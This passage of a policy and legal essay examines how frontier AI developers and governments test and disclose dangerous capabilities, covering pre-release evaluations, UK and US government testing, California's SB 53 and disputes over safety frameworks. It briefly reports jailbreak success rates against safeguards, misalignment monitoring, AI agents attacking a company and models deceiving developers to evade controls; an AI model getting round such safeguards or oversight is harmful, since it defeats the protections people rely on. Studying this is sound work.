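The knowledge scores alone would not have distinguished GPT-4o from o1, although GPT-4o was far more willing to help. The compliance rates alone would have made o1 look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro. But a thief who copied o1's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and removed its safeguards would have a model considerably better at chemistry than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The pre-mitigation result therefore matters most for the worst cases, including theft, jailbreaks and retraining. The post-mitigation result is a better guide to what ordinary users will get, and it shows whether the safeguards work.

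Bowen and colleagues did not have access to the models without safeguards, so their first test only approximated a pre-mitigation evaluation. Even a developer with full access can underestimate the worst case, because training a model to stop refusing can apparently make it less capable in other ways. McCaslin and colleagues note that on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, the version of o1 with safeguards scored higher than the one without.

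In court, the two scores are evidence for different parts of a negligence claim. A high pre-mitigation score proves that the developer knew what its safeguards had to block, so a jury could expect it to test them thoroughly. The post-mitigation score shows how well the safeguards had worked when the developer decided to release the model. A developer that published only the post-mitigation score could more easily present a jailbreak as an unforeseeable accident.

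### Proposals for readers and challengers

STREAM is written for people who can interpret a confidence interval. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built an online tool that presents the same evaluation data in two ways. One view shows researchers the settings and scoring rules. The other gives regulators and other non-specialists a plain-language summary of what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended audience or use. The caveat and the intended audience or use are the most useful to deployers, such as hospitals or banks, because they can show that a benchmark was not meant to support the decision a deployer is about to make.

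The tool also flags missing information, though it does not grade developers. Reuel and colleagues ran it on about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models. At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In just over half of 181 groups of scores from several organisations, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

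These figures cover all kinds of benchmarks, including mathematics and coding. Safety benchmarks were less likely than most to have results only from the developer. Reuel and colleagues collected much of the data from leaderboards and evaluation software. Their tool may therefore count a setting as missing when the developer has stated it in a long PDF, where a buyer comparing models would also have trouble finding it.

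In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short standard form. It has space for risk assessments by outsiders, with the assessor's name and a link to the full report. Developers would also have to publish a procedure for challenging their claims, identify the team responsible for answering, and set response deadlines. If a challenge succeeds, the developer should correct the claim or test again.

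This procedure would partly count as accountability in Bovens's sense, because a named team has to answer questions about the company's claims. But the developer would still judge the challenges itself and would face no consequences for rejecting a good one. The form is also useful only if there is something to report. When Dhar and colleagues filled one in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, they had to enter "N.A" for every safety evaluation and outside risk assessment.

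### The chemical and biological finding for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The company's safety framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, according to the summary of the model's *System Card* (2026). The company found only modest differences from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and no improvement on several weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can substitute for scarce human experts.

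Anthropic considers Opus 5.5 capable enough to need protections against weapons work, and is releasing it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A biotechnology company thinking of using the model should therefore expect some legitimate requests to fail. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that organisations whose biological research is affected can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic also says that the model did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons, and that it rarely refused harmless requests in the standard tests, which is probably all that a firm using it only for accounting needs to know.

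The CB-2 finding is harder for an outsider to assess because it is a claim that the model lacks an ability. It rests on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, so anyone who doubts the earlier judgement of that model has reason to doubt this one. In July, the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* had already criticised similar reasoning, asking why Fable 5 needed stronger biology filters than Opus 5, which looked slightly better at virology than Mythos 5. In thezvi's summary, Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks. A skilled user might be able to correct such habits with better instructions. Readers therefore need to know how hard the testers tried to overcome these weaknesses before relying on them.

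Now suppose that in November somebody uses Opus 5.5 to get past a difficult step in making a toxin, and an investigator has to establish how it happened. The system card would be a useful starting point. It is dated, and it proves that Anthropic foresaw the general danger, since the company treated the model as able to help with known weapons. The investigator would then need records that even a card meeting all 28 STREAM criteria would not supply:

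- **The system as it was on that day.** Developers reach the model under the name "claude-opus-5-5", according to Help Net Security, but that name does not identify the filters running alongside it. Filters can change after release. As Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported on 7 August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. "The same safeguards as Fable 5" could therefore mean different things in July and September.
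- **The dated decision on CB-2.** The investigator would want to know who made it, which results they had seen, and which definition of the threshold they applied. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among recent changes to its framework.
- **Internal dissent in full.** STREAM calls for a brief summary of notable disagreements and lets the developer omit sensitive parts. The original messages would show who objected, when, and whether the people approving the release read the objections.
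- **Raw test transcripts.** A "weakness" is the testers' interpretation of what a model did. Another biologist reading the same transcripts might conclude that the model had nearly succeeded.
- **The user's conversation.** No document published on release day can contain it.

External evaluators may hold some of these records. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists the evaluation organisation METR and a firm called Frontier Design among those that tested the model before release. If these evaluators examined the relevant risk and kept their findings, their files could help an investigator check Anthropic's account.

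### Publishing results without publishing the hazard

Some of those records should stay private. A full transcript from a weapons test could explain how to obtain a dangerous agent or complete a critical step. A detailed account of how testers got past the filters would help others do the same. Publishing the test questions would also make the test useless if later models learned the answers in training, as they may.

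Developers can often remove the dangerous words from a test question and leave enough for a reader to judge the test. McCaslin and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented question about modifying a pathogen. They black out the organism, the property and the gene, but the reader can still see that answering requires a detailed laboratory protocol. They replace the steps in the sample answer with a note that four steps, totaling about 600 words, are missing. They also state how difficult the question is compared with the rest of the test. Anthropic could have answered much of the criticism of its private 33-question test by publishing a single redacted question of this kind.

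Where redaction would remove too much, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give the full details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, which then provides a statement for publication in the system card. A developer that does this loses no marks under STREAM for keeping the details from the public. Bowen and colleagues would go further and let government institutes test the models without safeguards, under strict security, so that officials need not rely on the developer's description.

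A third party's statement is only as useful to a deployer as the deployer's trust in that party, which the developer may have chosen and whose access it may have controlled. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold details of elicitation either because they would help attackers or because they are valuable to competitors. A reader cannot tell which reason applies to a given redaction. The third party could at least state the reason for each one and confirm that it had seen the missing text.

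Depositing the material with government institutes may matter more for accountability than the published statement. In one of STREAM's examples, the developer tells the British and American institutes on a stated date which results would lead it to raise a model's risk rating. It could not easily change those conditions later and deny having done so. Courts can already examine sensitive evidence without publishing it, as with the sealed transcripts in the Raine case. But a court can use an institute's copy only if the institute has kept it and the law allows the court to obtain it.

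## Government tests before release, and who may see the results

A developer can deposit sensitive test material only with an institute willing to test models and keep records. Government bodies in Britain and the United States test powerful models before release, and the developer and the state see the results first. The British institute publishes some of what it finds. The White House has refused to publish even the rules of the American process, and a nonprofit group is suing to obtain them.

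### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its methods during its first year, so some details may have changed. The institute chose models likely to match or beat the best then available, and tested some before release and others afterwards. It tested whether the models could help with chemical, biological and computer attacks, harm users and society, or carry out long tasks without supervision. It also looked for weak safeguards.

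The institute asks developers for more access than customers get. It wants the version that will go on sale, a second version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch other safeguards on and off. This access lets it measure pre-mitigation results directly, which Bowen and colleagues could only approximate. It also wants to talk to the developers' own testers and see their results.

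Time for testing before release is often short. Under the institute's plan, automated tests take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting. If the results raise concerns, staff spend another week or two testing by hand, and the most thorough work can take several weeks more. To save time, staff write and approve their methods and a draft report before the model arrives. This also makes it harder to redefine success after seeing the scores, though outsiders can check that only if the institute publishes the plan.

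The institute aims to give developers its results before release, while they can still strengthen their safeguards. It does not treat those results as approval, because it considers the science "too nascent" for an outside test to certify that a system is safe. A developer that cites such a test as proof of safety is therefore claiming more than the institute does.

As one of its conditions, the institute wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests, which keeps the questions usable on later models. But the institute may then hold the only transcripts, which could make them hard for a court to obtain. A plaintiff in California could use discovery to get the report the developer received, but would have to ask a foreign government for the transcripts.

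### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Gizmodo reported that the company gave it only to a limited group of organisations, to look for security flaws. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the results of two kinds of test. One kind is "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

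The other kind of test simulates an attack on a whole network. The institute built a corporate network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to capture, an estimated 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview captured it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had captured it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack the equipment.

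The institute's test networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access to the network. It could not say whether the model would get into well-defended ones. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs. Publishing this advice was sensible because most readers could not use the model but might have to defend themselves against one like it.

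Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute tested a newer version in May, which captured "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and the industrial network in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance, but no model had captured the industrial network before. Both versions were called "Mythos Preview", just as every version of GPT-4o had shared one name.

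The April report would help prove in court that the danger was public knowledge by a certain date. It would be of little help in judging Anthropic's conduct, because the institute did not state when it got access, what it told the company before the announcement, or whether its findings influenced the decision to limit the release.

### The American framework

In the United States, CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is the main federal testing unit. Gizmodo reported that CAISI works with developers to evaluate their models before release and shares information about the models with the public. President Trump added a more formal process by signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026.

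Protect Democracy, the nonprofit group that is suing, sets out the terms of the order in its *Complaint* (2026). Federal agencies had 60 days to create classified benchmarks for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework for reviewing them. A developer that takes part asks the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to anyone else. The framework also provides for "trusted partners", organisations that get the model before its general release.

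The agencies met their deadline, but Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would receive the details. The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among these companies. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If the 30 days are as exclusive as the complaint suggests, the British institute might not get access until they end.

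Just Security points out that the order cites no statute that would allow compulsory review, and argues that courts would quickly stop the government from requiring a licence without such a statute. A developer can therefore refuse to take part, at least formally.

A developer may not feel free to stay out of the framework. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never before used its export powers to control access to an AI model. Access to Mythos 5 resumed at first only for trusted partners, and the bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary"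 in name only. The directive came before the framework existed, so it does not prove that the government would punish a company for staying out, but it gives other developers a good reason to cooperate.

### The Protect Democracy suit

On 7 August Protect Democracy requested the rules under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records unless an exemption applies. On 1 September it sued four agencies in federal court in Washington: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The group wanted the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of those involved and the legal authority for the process. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks.

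In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), Protect Democracy asked the court to order quick disclosure. The group argued that each new model goes through the review under rules that outsiders cannot examine in time to matter, and that California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

The White House argues that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. A White House official had also said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official implied that agencies can choose what unclassified material to release, but the Freedom of Information Act gives them much less discretion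 than that.

The government gave its legal reasons on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary of the government's letter, reports that the agencies found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a model.

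The case for withholding those messages seems strongest. Officials say they drew the partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, and the act protects confidential business information. The government's reasons for withholding the framework are harder to accept. It invokes an exemption for classified information, although the White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified all or part of it later. The government also invokes an exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice, which fits a draft order better than a finished set of rules that companies have been following.

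Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these claims by 6 November, and none appears to have followed by early December. Congress may get the records before the public does, because the act's exemptions do not apply to Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. A committee could subpoena the framework, though the White House could resist.

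### Arguments for and against confidentiality

An unreleased model is a valuable trade secret. The British institute gives each company and each pre-release test a code name, and only people on a list can see the details. If developers expected every finding to reach the press, they might hand over their models late or tell testers less about weaknesses their own staff had found. The Raine lawsuit gives them another reason to worry, since a published score can end up in a legal complaint.

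Government testers can also use information that nobody else has. Officials may know which software a hostile state is trying to break into, or which step a known weapons programme failed at. A test based on that knowledge measures a more realistic danger than a public benchmark, but publishing the test would reveal what the officials know. Publishing the exact thresholds might also tempt a developer to train a model to score just below them.

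These are good reasons to keep test questions, transcripts and intelligence secret, but much weaker reasons to hide a general summary of the results. They hardly apply to the procedure for choosing trusted partners. The British institute described Mythos Preview's abilities without publishing a guide to attacking networks. Readers still depend on the institute's choice of what to publish, because they cannot tell which findings it withheld.

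Without even a summary, the American review is of little use to customers. Suppose a hospital is considering a model released in November. The government may have found no serious danger, or it may have agreed to the release only with extra filters. The model may have fallen below the threshold for review, or the developer may never have taken part. The hospital should respond differently in each case, but it can't tell which one applies.

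Secrecy can also distort a trial. In a hypothetical case, government testers warn a developer that its model can break into the control systems of water utilities. The developer then releases the model, and an attacker uses it against a utility. If the utility sued, the warning would be strong evidence of what the developer knew. But if the warning drew on classified information, the utility's lawyers might never see it, while the developer could still tell the jury that its model had been through federal review. Jurors could easily mistake the review for approval, even if the law did not treat it as approval.

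A confidential review can still hold a developer accountable to the state. In Bovens's terms, officials are a forum if they can question the company and impose consequences, and the June directive showed how severe those consequences can be. But somebody should also be able to question the officials about their own decisions. The Next Web notes that companies cannot publicly challenge thresholds they are not allowed to see. A company left off the list of trusted partners cannot find out whether officials doubted its security or favoured its competitor. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein described the directive against Anthropic as "standardless", which is a good reason for written standards that a court can read.

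The June order also created GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws. It depends on legal protections that were due to expire on 30 September, so Congress had to decide whether to extend them without having seen the terms on which companies take part.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies could give outsiders some of this access themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

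An evaluator who works inside the company could see both a bad result and how staff responded to it, which would help in judging whether the developer took reasonable care. But a promise of access does not include a right to publish. If the company can veto a report, the evaluator may improve the company's release decisions without giving customers or courts anything they can use. The contracts would need to settle who approves publication, how long the company may delay it, and whether evaluators can keep copies of their evidence. OpenAI set one precedent when it invited the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate its agents' July attack on the company Hugging Face, and the groups published their own analysis.

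On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord in which they agreed to audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). The signatories include Anthropic and OpenAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, so a company could apparently break it without a legal penalty.

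Anthropic has proposed a firmer system in a draft federal bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term danger of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Officials would therefore have to defend their evidence in court, which they did not have to do in June. The threshold would exclude many serious harms, including deaths like Adam Raine's. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting.

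## California's SB 53: penalties for breaking a published safety framework

The federal review is voluntary, at least formally, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The governor signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

### What developers must publish and report

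The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law deals only with catastrophic risk, so it doesn't cover a death like Adam Raine's. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

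A large developer must explain in its framework how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what protections it applies in response to its assessments, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The law sets no thresholds itself. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses and any restrictions, and summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Because the law requires only a summary of the assessments, a card could satisfy it and still fail most of the 28 STREAM criteria.

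| What a large developer must provide | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed at least once a year, with material changes and the reasons for them published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
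| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Disclosure of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. Three require actual harm: death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers must report this fourth kind even if nobody has been harmed.

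The public will see little of the incident reports and the summaries of internal risks, because both are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals once a year, which may reveal a trend but will not help a hospital decide whether to stop using a particular model. Officials can pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, so the reports are more useful for oversight than for customers' decisions.

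The law also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, and bars large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Internal test results would matter in cases under these rules, as they do in the eight states' deception suits against OpenAI.

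Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, so neither a victim nor a customer can enforce the framework directly. But SB 53 leaves other legal rights intact, and a plaintiff in a negligence case might cite a developer's violation of its framework as evidence of carelessness. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation. The maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so a company that ignored one of its own rules for a month might have committed one violation or thirty.

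### From company policy to legal standard

Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies that helped companies make their own decisions. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its framework violates the law even if nobody is harmed. A judge can therefore assess a release committee by the same rules the committee used to make its decisions.

The Attorney General's task under SB 53 is easier than that of the Raine family's lawyers because the court can start from what the developer promised. In a negligence case, a jury has to work out what a reasonably careful developer would have done. The state also avoids writing test scores into a statute, where they could be out of date within months.

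But the law can penalise a company for having made a clear promise. Suppose two developers each have a model that scores 62% on a test of help with biological weapons. The first has promised to hold back any model that scores above 60% until outside testers have failed to break its filters. The second has promised only to consider further safeguards "as appropriate". If both release their models without outside testing, the first has broken its framework and could face a penalty, while the second has probably complied with the law.

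A framework written for internal use may also cover a different range of risks from the law. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, published five months before SB 53 became law, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A disaster that killed 500 people would meet the statute's threshold but not the definition OpenAI used to set its own thresholds, although OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many smaller harms. A developer could write a separate framework to satisfy California and keep its more detailed policy for internal use, but lawyers might then dispute which document the court should apply.

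SB 53 also does little to preserve the evidence a court would need. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions. They must also keep the redacted text for five years, which would help an investigator. The retention duty covers only that text, not raw test transcripts or emails that mention the results.

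### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). The study scored what 12 companies had promised in their frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between the median and this best-practice score was widest for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, at 20% versus 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

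The 54% figure is more useful than the low scores alone. Low scores against the standards of airlines or nuclear plants are unsurprising, because AI companies have had much less time to develop their methods. The comparison with peers shows that companies could make much stronger commitments than most of them had, since some competitor had already made each one. However, Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contained a commitment without judging its quality, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

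Their main concern for accountability is discretionary wording. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe", with no measurable condition. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later without specifying them.

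Inside a company, wording like "as appropriate" can be sensible. A safety team that learns its virology test was too easy, as happened with the test OpenAI used for o3, needs to be able to disregard the score and run a harder test, and this wording allows that. The team's members also know which risks they discussed and can ask the person who made the decision.

An outsider can judge compliance only from the framework's text and the evaluation result. To prove a violation of "we may consider pausing", the Attorney General would have to show that nobody considered it, and one line in meeting minutes showing that someone did could defeat the case. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better for internal learning than for outside accountability. A company could serve both purposes by setting a default response to each evaluation result and allowing exceptions only if a named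 executive records the reasons. The safety team could still change course, and an investigator could compare its decision with the rule.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

A dispute over OpenAI's framework arose within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to put in place safeguards that its framework required at that level.

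These safeguards protect against a misaligned model, one that causes harm by acting on its own rather than by helping a malicious user. A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists each capability level, the risk it creates and the safeguards it calls for. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column includes protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI mentions "long-range autonomy" only in the risk column, where it means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without human direction.

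OpenAI says the Midas Project misread the table. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. It said it meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no evidence of long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy. A second table in the framework already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with long-range autonomy reaches High capability in any category, so under OpenAI's reading the separate line for cybersecurity would add very little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier outside analysis, also said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the safeguards for large-scale internal use.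 However, the reason given for the safeguards in the risk column does depend on autonomy, so a judge who read the row as a whole could find OpenAI's reading plausible.

OpenAI could have made the same argument in a way that fitted its framework better, by accepting that the requirement applied and arguing in a safeguards report that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. OpenAI uses these reports to explain why its protections are sufficient, and the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims that can support one. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a report on these risks.

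Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it says it had no robust test for that. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. Other results in the system card are mixed. CAISI, the federal testing unit, saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI thought its own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, a security company. Searching for software flaws for many hours also falls short of carrying out a complete attack without human direction.

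OpenAI classed the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that capability, but for autonomy it relied on a lack of evidence that the model had it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have applied the safeguards under either reading of the framework.

The disputed line in OpenAI's framework concerns large-scale use inside the company. The Midas Project alleged that the safeguards were missing before deployment, but selling the model to customers would not by itself violate that line. The Attorney General would need to find out how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model and when. The system card gives only part of the answer. In it, OpenAI says it was monitoring all internal use of Codex.

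A company deciding whether to buy the model would want to know how easily a malicious user could get past the filters, and would have little interest in any of the above. The card reports that the British AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts at each request.

The note about ambiguity could help or hurt OpenAI in court. It is some evidence of good faith, because the company disclosed its interpretation at the time. But SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements, not violations of the framework. The note also shows that OpenAI knew when it published the card that readers could take its rules to require the safeguards. If OpenAI had formally changed the wording before release, the public could have debated whether the new rule was wise, but the Midas Project would have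 had much less ground for alleging a violation.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The state sued OpenAI in November, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes claims of unfair competition and public nuisance over the testing of autonomous agents.

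### Anthropic's revised pause pledge

Companies are likely to make vaguer promises if the law penalises them for breaking clear ones. Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 did, seems at first to confirm this. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

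The new condition is harder for an outsider to check. Under the old pledge, an investigator would have asked whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate, which was difficult but concerned the company's own models and records. Now the investigator would also have to establish how far ahead Anthropic was, which depends partly on other companies' unreleased models, and people could disagree about which leads are "significant". Stelling and colleagues had warned that standards could fall across the industry if companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

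Anthropic, however, gave competition as its reason for the change. A company that stops alone may lose ground to less careful developers and achieve nothing for safety. That argument would apply equally without SB 53. Anthropic also added commitments in the same revision, which centers on regular risk reports and published safety roadmaps. The policy as a whole may therefore give outsiders more to read, even though they can no longer hold the company to its best-known promise.

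Before SB 53 took effect, Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification. Companies may therefore weaken their promises for reasons unrelated to penalties, and a revision made the same winter the law took effect is poor evidence that the law caused it. A better test would compare revisions by companies large enough for SB 53 to cover with revisions by smaller ones. If only the larger companies' frameworks became vaguer after January 2026, the law would be a more likely cause. Internal drafts and legal advice would be even better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

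SB 53 makes changes to a developer's safety framework easier to see. A large developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the justification must not be misleading. Customers and journalists can then compare the two versions. But the state cannot use this rule to stop a company from dropping a promise, provided the framework still covers the topics the law requires.

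### Outside audits

If companies keep their discretion, an outside auditor with access to their records could check how they use it. A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what a law or its own framework requires. An auditor who found the phrase "as appropriate" could ask for the test result, the meeting minutes and the reasons for the decision. Without an audit, the Attorney General would have to open an investigation to obtain these.

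Illinois has gone further than California by requiring annual audits from 2028 under its SB 315. Until then, officials enforcing SB 53 will depend heavily on employees and on watchdogs such as the Midas Project. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and they can sue an employer that retaliates. These employees may know of a broken promise long before outsiders do, but reporting it still puts their careers at risk.

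Annual audits are better suited to accountability than to most release decisions. Suppose a developer releases a model in March and the auditor reports the following January. By then, customers may have moved to a newer model. The report could still establish whether the company followed its framework in March, and staff who expect an audit may keep better records. To inform a release decision, an auditor would have to check the tests and safeguards beforehand, which is closer to the work of the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit.

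The developer may choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. California's AB 1405 addresses part of this problem through a state registry of AI auditors. A registry lets customers and officials identify the auditors, but it can protect auditors' independence only if the state sets conditions for joining and can remove those who break them. Another approach, associated with California's SB 813, offers developers legal protection in exchange for testing and disclosure.

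The external audits promised under the White House accord are voluntary, but SB 53 could still apply to what a developer tells the public about them. If a developer announced that an auditor had approved its controls against catastrophic risk when the auditor had found serious faults, California could treat the announcement as a misleading statement. The developer would face less legal risk if it said nothing about the audit.

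An auditor cannot make up for a framework that commits the developer to very little. If a company has promised only to "consider" safeguards, the auditor may have to report that it kept its promise merely because it considered them. Auditors become much more useful if the law also lets them judge whether the framework is adequate, but they would then need a standard that the developer did not write.

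### The First Amendment challenge to AB 2013

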